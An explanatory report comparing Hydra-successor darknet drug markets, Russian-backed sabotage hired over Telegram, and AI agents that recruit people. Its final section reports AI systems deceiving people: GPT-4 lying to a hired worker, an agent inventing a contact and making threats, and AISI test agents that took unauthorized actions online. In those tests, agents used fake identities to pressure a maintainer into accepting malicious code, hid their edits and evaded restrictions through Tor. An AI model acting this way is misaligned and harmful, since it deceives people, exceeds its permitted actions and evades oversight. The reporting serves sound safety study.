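Global Ledger's total for nine months is higher than TRM's for the whole year. TRM counts only money coming in, while Global Ledger counts bitcoin that "moved across" the markets, which could include the same money more than once. Kraken's 70% share is probably more reliable than the total, since any double counting should affect all five markets about equally. If Kraken does have 70% of the trade, seizing its servers would cause nearly as big a shock as in 2022, whereas seizing the largest market at the end of 2023 would have removed little more than a third of the trade.

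### Why shops could hire again so quickly

Hydra's closure may have hurt shops such as CaifCoin and Republic, but they could still recruit strangers in a war zone. By June 2022, about two months after the seizure, CaifCoin was looking for couriers in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city where Russian forces had lifted their blockade only a month before. Republic was hiding free samples in occupied Kherson.

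Rehiring was routine for shops because high turnover meant they had to keep recruiting whether or not their market was open. They advertised on forums and Telegram and reached the same kind of applicant as before. A Russian journalist blamed the growing number of couriers on low wages, inflation and a lack of prospects, none of which had anything to do with Hydra.

Courier training did not depend on Hydra either. RAMP first published the 26-page manual that couriers use, Hydra updated it after RAMP closed, and anyone could download it. Customers who became couriers already knew how a dead drop worked, and the shops had their own trainers. Kraken later set up training departments, including one for carriers.

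Shops could not easily take their reputations with them, because their ratings and their customers' records of honest purchases were on the seized servers. Buyers had to judge sellers afresh, which may explain much of the fraud in 2022. The new markets' operators had to rebuild escrow, reviews and dispute services before shops could offer strangers the same assurance.

Kraken's founders are unidentified, but Daly and Shortis report a belief that former Hydra staff run it. Kommersant's *Улетный форум* (2026) ("High-flying forum"), which draws on the Russian investigation of Kraken, reports that buyers, staff and shops all moved there from Hydra. Two of the accused had worked for Hydra, one since 2020 and the other since 2021. Another got her job through someone she had corresponded with on Hydra's forums. WayAway, one of Hydra's founding forums, also advertised Kraken after Hydra closed.

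According to Digital Money Box, shops have also begun to buy hosting, payment handling and logistics as ready-made services from outside firms. A shop that does this needs the market mainly for customers and escrow, so it should lose less when a market closes.

The recovery may have depended more on lax policing in Russia than on couriers. TRM attributes the Russian markets' steady profits to limited enforcement and high corruption, and noted in 2022 that they took fewer precautions with their bitcoin addresses than Western markets did. More than 140 Western markets have opened and closed since 2013, while there have been fewer than 15 Russian markets in all. In a country where police went after each new market, shops might not have found a stable place to regroup.

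Western police have kept pursuing sellers after their markets closed. Help Net Security's *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (2026) describes a campaign by Europol and police in 14 countries against people who had traded on five markets that were already offline, none of them a successor to Hydra. No campaign on that scale is known to have followed against Hydra's shops, most of which were in Russia, where German and American police could not arrest anyone. Europol's 2026 assessment still lists the quick replacement of closed markets as a current trend, so arresting former sellers has not prevented it in the West either.

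### Dead drops in other countries

Dead drops were spreading before Hydra closed. RAMP had inspired a Ukrainian market called Psyco, and Georgia had one called Matanga, whose couriers were hiding about $35,000 worth of drugs a day in 2020. Daly and Shortis consider dead drops established in Ukraine, Georgia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan and Moldova. In some of these countries the system works without a large darknet market. Ukrainian buyers mostly use shops on Telegram and on forums outside the big Russian markets, and a courier in Bishkek said that "absolutely everything" there went through Telegram, including job advertisements.

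People took the system abroad as well as copying it. A Georgian harm-reduction group said that Russians who emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine had set up many of Georgia's Telegram drug channels. One shop owner told Daly and Shortis about running separate shops for Russia and Sri Lanka. In August 2025 a Russian-language market called Chimera opened for Thailand and parts of India. TRM found stickers advertising it in Goa and thinks it mainly serves Russian speakers in the places it covers.

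Daly and Shortis suggest that dead drops are most likely to catch on where drug laws are strict, drug use carries a heavy stigma, and buyers are not already used to ordering by post. Former Soviet countries fit this description fairly well. Scandinavia is harder to explain, because MoominMarket, which opened there in the summer of 2025, offers dead drops in several large cities as well as postal delivery. Buyers who can already order by post may still pay for faster delivery. But TRM has so far identified only two Western markets that offer both delivery methods, and one of them, Bazaar, probably has a Russian administrator.

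South Korea has strict drug laws and a growing trade in drugs sold through Telegram and delivered by dead drop. In June 2023 its president declared an "all-out war" on online drug sellers after several teenagers were caught buying from them. That August the Seoul police made over 300 arrests connected with online drug shops. They said most sellers relied on dead drops. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency and then collected the drugs from public places such as apartment building entrances.

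The published figure does not show whether investigators reached anyone above the couriers. Daly and Shortis do not divide the 300 into buyers, couriers, operators and owners, and a "seller" who hides packages may be a hired courier or somebody working alone. The total is large, but so are Russia's totals, and a police force that has just been told to fight a war on drug sellers has good reason to make many easy arrests.

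### The case against Kraken's staff

Russia's Interior Ministry opened a large investigation of Kraken in October 2024. By August 2026 it had accused 36 people and finished investigating four cases against 22 of them, who were reading the evidence before trial. Investigators counted at least 2,932 shops on the site between December 2022 and November 2025, and described at least 18 departments, including security, advertising and recruitment.

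The best-documented defendants are four alleged moderators of WayAway. Police arrested Dmitry Kononenko and a married couple, Alexandra and Alexander Grishin, near Moscow in August 2025, and Igor Maleyev in Volgodonsk a few days later. Investigators say Kononenko had run the forum since about May 2022. All four at first admitted taking part in a criminal organization. Kommersant reports that they now deny the charges, and that some say officers dictated their confessions after a rough arrest. The Grishins say they were each paid 100,000 rubles a month to write entertaining posts and had nothing to do with drugs.

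Almost a year into the case, prosecutors added four counts of helping with attempted drug sales, based on hidden packages of mephedrone found in one district outside Moscow. Each count carries 10 to 20 years. Alexandra Grishina's lawyer, Konstantin Yerokhin, said investigators could not charge someone with belonging to a criminal organization without tying the charge to specific crimes. Prosecutors had used packages in much the same way against Hydra's Gubko and Baykov.

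Defence lawyers argue that Kraken's moderators, who numbered about a hundred, "did not even know" who led the organization. If so, compartmentalization also protected Kraken's founders from their own office staff. Investigators know the founders only by nicknames such as Professor and Red Diamond. Yet Yerokhin also says that Grishina has "valuable material" and that she asked for a cooperation agreement months ago but has had no answer. Her offer may be worth little, since a defendant facing decades in prison has reason to exaggerate what she knows.

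On 28 October 2026 the Interior Ministry announced that it had shut down a darknet market's forum and the five cryptocurrency exchange services its organizers used to convert their income into ordinary money. Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, reported that police had obtained records of more than 185,000 exchange transactions. The ministry did not name the market, but it said police had detained five moderators since August 2025, which fits the Kraken case. RIA Novosti, the state news agency, called the five "organizers" in its headline and "alleged moderators" in its summary.

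The exchange records may prove more useful than the moderators, since investigators also reached Hydra's core through money and servers. As of late 2026, though, no founder of a successor market is publicly known to face charges, and the ministry said it was still looking for the leaders.

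## Saboteurs hired over Telegram in Europe

Russian police may have had leads from Hydra's couriers that they never followed, but European police investigating sabotage have had strong reason to follow theirs, because they suspect that a hostile government is paying for it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people across Europe have burned warehouses and shops, vandalized buildings and posted incendiary parcels, often for strangers who contacted them online. In three of these cases, court proceedings or prosecutors' statements have revealed enough to show how far up the chain investigators could get from the person they arrested.

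The recruiting resembles the way Hydra's shops found couriers. An unseen handler recruits, instructs and pays each worker through a messaging app. Handlers often start with small sums for simple tasks, then raise the pay and assign more serious work, according to *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. Handlers often pay in cryptocurrency, and many of the recruits need the money badly.

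Some handlers recruit through advertisements. Grey Zone is a Telegram channel with over 500,000 subscribers that represents the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company. In 2023 and 2024 it carried at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to write to an account called Privet Bot ("privet" is Russian for "hi"). OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* describes one advertisement with footage that purported to show sabotage in Romania, but the sabotage never took place. The Russian government denies any connection with the attacks.

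### A warehouse in East London

In March 2024 Dylan Earl was a 20-year-old cocaine dealer living with his parents in Leicester. He had joined a Wagner chat on Telegram the previous summer and was soon exchanging messages with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. The fullest description of what he did for them is the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the judge's remarks when she sentenced him and five other young men.

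The target was two warehouses in East London from which two companies sent goods, including satellite equipment, to Ukraine. On 20 March Earl offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who passed it to a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah invited two more men, Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver through his mother. Late that night Rose poured petrol around the building and lit it while Mensah livestreamed the scene to Earl. Nobody was hurt, but the fire caused about £1.3 million in damage and residents of the flats next door had to leave.

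Only Earl was in touch with the handlers and knew that the job came from Wagner. The other men learned the purpose afterwards, and the jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement.

Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, Reeves and Mensah about a week later, and Rose and Asmena on 1 August. So they caught the most senior member in Britain first, rather than working up to him from the man with the petrol. The judge did not explain how they found Earl. According to Counter Terrorism Policing, local officers handled the fire until they learned about another warehouse. This was presumably the one in Spain, belonging to one of the same two companies, that somebody set on fire ten days after the London attack.

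Earl deleted messages and told others to do the same, and Telegram's secret chats disappear from both phones when one side deletes them. Police still recovered enough to show that Privet Bot had asked him whether he could get into bank accounts holding money meant for Ukraine. Earl had also discussed burning a warehouse in the Czech Republic, kidnapping a Russian dissident in London, and attacking the dissident's restaurant and wine shop, but his arrest stopped those plans.

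Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency for the fire. His phone held a screenshot of a cryptocurrency balance of £58,425, but he was selling cocaine wholesale, so the balance is weak evidence of payment from Wagner. The judge did not mention any attempt to trace the €5,000 to its sender.

The handlers had some of the same problems as Hydra's shop owners. The BBC's *Dealer waged 'sustained terror campaign' for Russia in UK* reports that Earl was due £9,000 but got less because he went ahead early without his handler's approval. The judge understood that the handlers were unhappy with how clumsily the men had done the job. Privet Bot told Earl that he would need advance approval for the place and time of the next fire. Reeves was expecting £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. Together, these promises came to about three times what the handler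 had offered Earl. Mensah and Reeves spent weeks chasing the money, and there is no evidence that Mensah ever got it.

Earl was sentenced to 17 years in custody and six on licence, meaning supervised release. Reeves got 13 years in total. For the arson, Mensah, Rose and Asmena each got between seven and nine years in custody, plus a year on licence. Their lawyers argued that the court should not treat the fire as connected with terrorism for men who had not known its purpose. The judge disagreed, comparing them to a burglar who steals a locked case without asking what is in it. If it turns out to hold medicine for a gravely ill person, the crime is worse, whatever the burglar knew. The terrorism connection still increased the men's sentences, but by less because they had not known of it. At least in an English court, a worker who takes anonymous orders can therefore get a longer sentence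 because of the employer's motive, even without knowing it.

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. The judge found that Wagner had commissioned the fire, but she said that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture." Earl was the only person in the group who had dealt with the handlers, so investigators could learn nothing about them from the other arrests. Earl did not need to meet the handlers, which is why people have asked whether an AI agent could do their job.

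### A shop in Vilnius

Early on 9 May 2024, an explosive device set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius, Lithuania. The fire was put out quickly and nobody was hurt. Four days later, police arrested Daniil Bardadim, a 17-year-old Ukrainian. He was on his way to Latvia to carry out another attack, according to Flis, Gielewska and colleagues in *Crossing NATO Lines*, a joint investigation by journalists in several countries.

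Bardadim pleaded guilty. In November 2025 a Vilnius court sentenced him to three years and four months, according to *Man sentenced in Lithuania over attack on behalf of Russian intelligence* (2025) by LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster. Prosecutors had asked for four years. Newsday (2025) reported that he and another person had agreed to the attacks at a secret meeting in Poland, so the recruitment did not happen entirely online. Polish police detained the second suspect.

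By March 2025 Lithuanian prosecutors had blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU, for the IKEA fire, but on the day of the sentence they were still investigating who had been behind it. Lithuanian prosecutors and criminal police investigating a series of parcel explosions had already said in September 2025 that Tomas Dovgan Stabačinskas, a citizen of both Lithuania and Russia, and Yaroslav Mikhailov had coordinated the explosions and also had links to the fire.

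Physical goods helped connect the two cases. Flis and colleagues report that Bardadim was carrying the same explosives that the people behind the parcels used, and had got them from Aleksandr Šuranovas, who later posted the parcels. With Hydra's shops too, the drugs were probably a better trail to follow than the messages.

### Four parcels

On 19 July 2024 Šuranovas allegedly sent four parcels from Vilnius, two to Britain and two to Poland, through the delivery companies DHL and DPD. One caught fire at Leipzig airport shortly before workers would have loaded it onto a cargo plane. Another burned in a lorry near Warsaw, and a third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham. The fourth failed, and Polish security officers seized it. The damage was less than €700,000, but a fire on the plane could have brought it down.

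Police in Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Britain formed a joint team, with help from the United States, Canada, Latvia and Estonia. By March 2026 it had identified 22 suspects, according to *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (2026) by Eurojust, the European Union agency that helps prosecutors work across borders. Five men are on trial in Vilnius, in a case that fills 42 volumes, and five in Warsaw. The Vilnius defendants face up to ten years and the Warsaw defendants face life, although prosecutors regard the two cases as parts of one operation.

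All ten suspects deny knowingly working for Russian intelligence, according to UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*, and neither court had reached a verdict by autumn 2026. The account of who did what is therefore still an allegation, and much of it comes from journalists.

In that account, the work was divided almost as much as in a Hydra shop. Andrei Baburov, a retired naval officer in St Petersburg, asked Vasilijs Kovacs, an old friend in Latvia, to drive a package of massage pillows to Vilnius. Kovacs says he had no idea what was inside. Vyacheslav Chebanenko, a Ukrainian who probably did not know Kovacs, took the package from Kovacs's parked car. Šuranovas was supposed to collect the repacked parcels from a flat but could not find the address. He might have asked for directions if he had understood the plan. Instead, the handlers called off the operation,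 moved the package around Europe for three weeks, and sent it back to Vilnius through Kovacs. The carriers therefore had to make the journey twice, which gave investigators two sets of trips to find.

The orders came from two Telegram accounts, "Jarik Deppa" and "Warrior". LRT (2025) reported that European investigators linked "Jarik Deppa" to Mikhailov. Security officials told Flis and colleagues that somebody at GRU headquarters ran "Warrior" and used it to send orders to Mikhailov, whom they described as a middle manager on contract.

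Chebanenko also named Mikhailov. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian bomb plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders* (2026) describes a July 2026 hearing in Warsaw where the judge read out Chebanenko's earlier statements. He first told investigators that the trip to Lithuania was his own idea, but later said that Mikhailov had paid him and given him instructions. He said he had worried about being set up with drugs, but Mikhailov told him there were none and that he would not do that to a friend. Chebanenko also claims that he refused to activate the devices, whereas Flis and colleagues report that he activated them and then switched them off on Mikhailov's orders. He told the court that investigators had driven him to interrogations with a bag over his head and that he had often just agreed with them. So his statements are weak evidence about his own role, but other evidence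 also points to Mikhailov.

Some of the smaller participants knew enough to bargain with. According to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, the Lithuanian prosecutor Artūras Urbelis said that several suspects had cooperated and that the authorities had released them from criminal liability. Hydra's couriers rarely seem to have had such an offer. Someone who had once driven a package to Vilnius probably didn't know much more than a courier who had worked for a shop for months, so the difference may be that the Lithuanian investigators wanted the information.

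### How many people

ICCT and the think tank GLOBSEC keep the most detailed public count. Between February 2022 and February 2026 they recorded 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators. They include an incident when they can confidently attribute it to Russia, so they often have to wait until an investigation has finished. In their latest update, 29 of the 41 incidents had happened before the period it was meant to cover.

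About 95% of the 172 people had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Forty-four had criminal records, and 25 were 21 or younger, including 11 under 18. About half had travelled to the target country for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros. Almost all wanted money, including most of the 26 whom ICCT classifies as believers in the Russian cause. ICCT counts Earl among the believers, although the judge thought that his political talk might have been role play and that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed."

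Some of the 172 took jobs from friends, former commanders or people they knew in prison rather than through Telegram. According to the charges, Kovacs was recruited by his son's godfather. Nobody appears to have published a separate figure for people recruited online by unknown handlers.

About 90% of these saboteurs acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups, which undermines the popular picture of a lone "disposable" agent and weakens compartmentalization. A courier for a Hydra shop usually didn't know the other couriers, but Mensah knew Reeves from college and Rose lived near him. Police who catch one member of such a group can find the rest fairly easily, but that doesn't necessarily bring them any closer to the handler.

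The count is also a poor guide to how often saboteurs get caught, because it depends on investigators having found out who did it. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while ICCT's list has 15 incidents in Germany for all four years. Many of the 320 may have been accidents or ordinary crimes, but ICCT notes that the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators. The three cases here are therefore among the more successful investigations, and in the typical case police may have no worker to question.

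### Identifying a handler and arresting one

| Case | Workers | Who gave the orders | Handler arrested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London warehouse, March 2024 | Six men convicted, one of them for not reporting what he knew | Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, whose users nobody has publicly identified | No |
| IKEA in Vilnius, May 2024 | One convicted; another detained in Poland | Investigators name Mikhailov and Stabačinskas | No |
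| Parcels, July 2024 | Ten on trial | Mikhailov, allegedly, and "Warrior", whose user prosecutors have not named | No, unless Bezrukavy counts as one |

Alexander Bezrukavy, the one possible exception, is the only Russian on trial in Warsaw. NV's *Poland refuses to extradite Russian GRU agent behind 2024 parcel attacks* (2025) cites a Polish newspaper that described him as a suspected coordinator. But Flis and colleagues report that he took orders from Mikhailov over Telegram for two test parcels to North America, which would make him closer to a worker. Police arrested Bezrukavy in Bosnia. Russia also requested his extradition, saying he was wanted for crimes there, but Bosnia sent him to Poland in February 2025. Chebanenko insists that he knew nothing about the massage pillows.

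Mikhailov got away when Polish police detained people working for him. Poland has asked Azerbaijan to extradite him, and Lithuania has issued an international warrant. In November 2025 officials from five Western countries told The Washington Post that he was in Azerbaijan, where the authorities were watching him but had not formally detained him. The heads of Russia's three main intelligence agencies had personally pressed Azerbaijan to return him, according to United24 Media's *Western intelligence faces off with Moscow over custody*, which relayed the report. Russia had been looking for Mikhailov over arms smuggling since at least 2015, dropped the search in 2022, and put him back on its wanted list in March 2025. Flis and colleagues suspect Russia relisted him to have grounds to ask for him if police in a Western country caught him.

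Sources disagree about his name and nationality. Kyiv Independent's *Russians with spy ties behind 2024 parcel explosions in Europe, Lithuania says* (2025) gives the Lithuanian version, in which he is Daniil Gromov, a Ukrainian with Russian papers in the name of Mikhailov. Flis and colleagues describe him as a Russian called Mikhailov who used false Ukrainian passports, one of them in the name of Gromov. Polish prosecutors also call him a Russian.

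The Lithuanian prosecutors' progress further up the chain is also easy to overstate. According to Jauns.lv's *Lietuvā tiesās piecas personas par sprādzienbīstamiem sūtījumiem uz Lielbritāniju un Poliju*, Urbelis said that international cooperation had let them identify the organizers. Sud.ua reported on the same case that they had not yet identified any organizers among Russian intelligence officers. Both can be true if Urbelis meant people like Mikhailov and Baburov, in which case the prosecutors would have identified the contractors but not the officers who hired them. Journalists have named two GRU officers, but journalists don't have to prove their claims in court.

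Other suspects are out of reach because they are in Russia or Belarus. Lithuania suspects Baburov of organizing the transport and has a warrant out for him, but he lives in St Petersburg and has told reporters how guilty he felt. Lithuanian officials also showed journalists photographs of the men they were looking for, including one of a man standing beside a Russian flag in Moscow. Poland is looking for two men it accuses of sabotaging a railway line in November 2025, who left for Belarus immediately afterwards. They are accused of doing the job themselves, so a friendly country can protect workers as well as handlers.

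These cases help to separate two explanations for why arrests of Hydra's couriers led nowhere: the couriers knew too little, or the police did too little. Mikhailov's workers may have known him only as an account or an acquaintance, but investigators still identified him. When police from several countries combine what they learn from several arrests, workers' ignorance protects the person who hired them less than it seems to.

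Mikhailov made their job easier by taking part in at least four operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each arrested worker who had dealt with a handler gave police a one-in-five chance of identifying that handler, independently of the others. Ten such arrests would then succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

In London only Earl had dealt with the handlers, so six arrests gave police just one lead to them. Hydra's arrests were spread even more thinly. A cautious guess of 4,000 convictions a year across 4,500 shops is less than one per shop. Russian police could have got several leads to the same shop operator only by pooling cases from different years or cities, and there is little sign that they did. Having so many small employers may therefore have helped protect Hydra, whereas a few busy handlers ran several of the sabotage operations.

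The comparison has limits because intelligence agencies helped with the parcel case, and they can watch foreign officials in ways that a drug squad cannot. They would not have given that kind of attention to a shop owner who sold mephedrone in one city.

The people at Hydra's core were in some ways less protected from arrest than those running the sabotage network. Hydra's administrators and many of its shop owners lived in Russia, where police could arrest them and eventually did arrest Baykov and Gubko. If the prosecutors in Warsaw and Vilnius are right, the core of the sabotage network is part of the Russian state, so Russian police will not arrest its members on Poland's behalf. Investigators could also seize Hydra's servers because they were in Germany. If the people behind "Warrior" are Russian officers, they can avoid arrest by staying in Russia. Mikhailov's trouble began because he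 left.

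## AI agents that hire or persuade people

An AI agent could in principle recruit someone by message, as Dylan Earl's handlers did. Researchers were interested in this possibility well before any website let agents hire people.

The best-known early case dates from March 2023, when OpenAI published a safety report on its model GPT-4. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had given the model a task that involved getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model made up the excuse that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for GPT-4, which could not use a browser, although people often retell this as the story of an AI that hired someone by itself.

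Agents can now use browsers, email and payment services themselves. Much of the news about agents hiring people still comes from publicity stunts, but researchers have also run some real experiments. In July 2026, one safety test turned into an incident.

### Who posts the tasks on RentAHuman

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman in February 2026. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and agents search the profiles or post tasks that anyone can apply for. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that workers receive cryptocurrency after finishing the job, and describes the site as probably a gimmick. RentAHuman holds the money in escrow until the job is finished, as Hydra did.

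RentAHuman attracted far more workers than tasks. It had about 73,000 users and a few dozen tasks at first, and less than a week later it claimed 377,000 users and 11,000 tasks, according to Wilkins in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*. Many posts on the task board came from people advertising themselves, including a Swiss architect.

The number of tasks was also misleading. On 20 February RentAHuman claimed 12,049 on its homepage, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing that day and found 303. A single listing can have places for many workers, and one that pays people to follow an Instagram page may have room for 500. The 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places, so the site had evidently counted those instead of listings. Its user numbers need similar care. RentAHuman now claims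 more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, but Gizmodo found that in February only a fraction of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid, according to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026).

Two studies have tried to establish who posts the tasks. In the second, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) removed advertisements and other posts that were not real tasks.

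| | Mehta and Deshkumar | YeckehZaare |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the listings | 20 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Sign of an automated poster | 99 came through a channel meant for software (33%) | 72 had a label naming an agent or bot (9%) |
| Accounts or names behind those | 28 | 20 |
| Cancelled | 50 (17%) | 404 (52%) |

The two studies measured different things, so the difference between a third and a tenth does not show that agents' share of the tasks fell. In February the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that had come through the software channels. YeckehZaare's method would have found almost no agents in those listings. Users or the site set the labels, and outsiders cannot check them.

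Neither measure shows whether an AI decided to post the task. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the busiest software account posted 20 tasks, with a median gap of 28 seconds. No person types that fast, but a person could have written all 20 in advance and had a simple script post them. The real number of agents could also be higher, because an agent that controls an ordinary web browser would look like a human user.

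Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents." According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), agents that do post tasks usually act for the company or developer that connected them to the site. An agent cannot legally be an employer, but a court could normally find a person behind it.

A few listings look more like the work of an agent. One account called Clawdia wanted someone to bring a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account wrote "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, and 31 people applied. Seven listings required workers to phone an organization and report what they learned, and the answers went directly to a computer program. Mehta and Deshkumar cannot rule out a human operator in the cases that look most autonomous.

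Other listings were plain fraud. Eight were for creating accounts in bulk, and four were for posing as another person at work, for example in job interviews. Some of these came through the ordinary website, so they are better evidence that people will misuse such a site than that agents will. Simple filters would have caught 51 abusive listings and only one harmless one, but the site did not appear to use such filters.

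Competing sites have hardly any tasks. When YeckehZaare collected the listings in May, Human Pages had one task and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had none open and GoHireHumans had four.

### How many tasks anyone finished

In February, requesters had marked 37 of the 303 tasks as completed, but only two of those had a recorded worker. Requesters can close a task without choosing anyone for it. Workers had taken on another 39 tasks and filled some of the places in nine more.

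The study gives conflicting totals for filled places, but even the highest, 295 of 12,049, is only 2.4%. Its totals for applications also conflict, but even the lower one, about 30,000, means at least a hundred applications for each filled place. Hydra's shops had to keep recruiting, whereas RentAHuman has plenty of willing people but too few customers who want to pay them.

Some people may have worked without appearing in these figures. One of the two researchers applied for a task that offered payment for following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application or paid for the work.

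The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers had a similar experience over two days in February. He offered himself at $20 an hour and then at $5, but no agent wrote to him, according to Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10 and heard nothing. Then an agent called Adi accepted him for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He stopped answering when he learned that the flowers were advertising for an AI start-up. Adi sent him ten messages within a day and then emailed him at work. The last job he tried was putting up flyers. He earned nothing, and The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that every task he tried was promotion for an AI company. Adi chose a worker and pestered him, which is a good part of what a handler does, but it could not keep him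 on the job once he lost interest.

In the best-known success, an agent called Lobsty Klawfman reportedly paid Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a Mexican content creator, $270 in March to release a lobster into the sea. The agent's anonymous operators told Futurism, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human*, that the agent had the idea and picked Alvarez from about 70 candidates. But they stepped in to make sure he would treat the lobster properly, and because the agent could not see photographs or video, they told it what he had sent. Alvarez released the lobster, then complained that nobody had paid him. The operators said the payment had gone through.

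The jobs had changed little by October. The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job," although Weiler had posted the job himself. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, and the listing gave no reason for the task. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) also reports that none of the four workers interviewed for the El País investigation had been hired by an AI, and that there were complaints about unpaid tasks.

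The Porto job is the more interesting of the two because the worker did not know its purpose or whether a person had requested it. The task was harmless, so the worker probably saw no need to ask.

The listings also show how remote employers check on workers. Almost half of the 779 tasks in May required the worker to act in the physical world. About 37% required photographs, as Hydra's shops did from their couriers, and 31% required something that identified the worker. Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare chose that comparison after seeing the data, and the 72 listings with an agent or bot label came from only 20 names, so the difference is a hypothesis for a later study to test.

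### Shops run by AI agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the experiment, called Project Vend, in June 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It could ask for physical help by email, and Andon Labs staff would restock the shelves. They also acted as the wholesalers, so most of the people Claudius dealt with were either running the experiment or working for Anthropic.

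Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it ran the shop at a loss. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. It told some of them to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 by the end.

Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at its contractor, Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, its replies sounded annoyed, and it threatened to find another company to do the restocking. It claimed to have signed the contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, and promised to deliver orders itself in a blue blazer and a red tie. A hired worker who received such messages would have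 had good reason to stop working for it, or at least to ask who was in charge.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer versions of Claude and gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. The shops spread to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. But when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic's staff still had to do the physical work and resolve the agents' problems with customers. In a separate trial that winter, journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded their newsroom's version to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged documents, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

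In 2026 Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna, which advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. This is the closest of these cases to an AI agent employing people. But Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the wages, so the staff did not have to trust Luna the way a Hydra courier had to trust a shop. An agent without a company behind it would have to persuade people to work without that guarantee, and Claudius's month in the office suggests that it might also run out of money to pay them.

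### The July 2026 test runs

The people in these experiments had agreed to deal with an AI, or at least to do a job, but in July 2026 an agent tried to get help from someone who had agreed to neither. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the test.

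AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used these fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

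The agent also sent messages and files directly to other people. One recipient suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm but warned that the agent came close to succeeding in several cases.

These activities lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed them because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, which the agent had used to get around some restrictions on GitHub, where the project is hosted. Tor had hidden the location of Hydra's servers for years, but its use in a government research system was unusual enough to set off an alarm. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Investigators could still examine the fake accounts, the edited posts and the code.

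The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, leaves open how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. A faulty prompt had also led agents in some runs to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. This cannot fully explain their behavior, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so.

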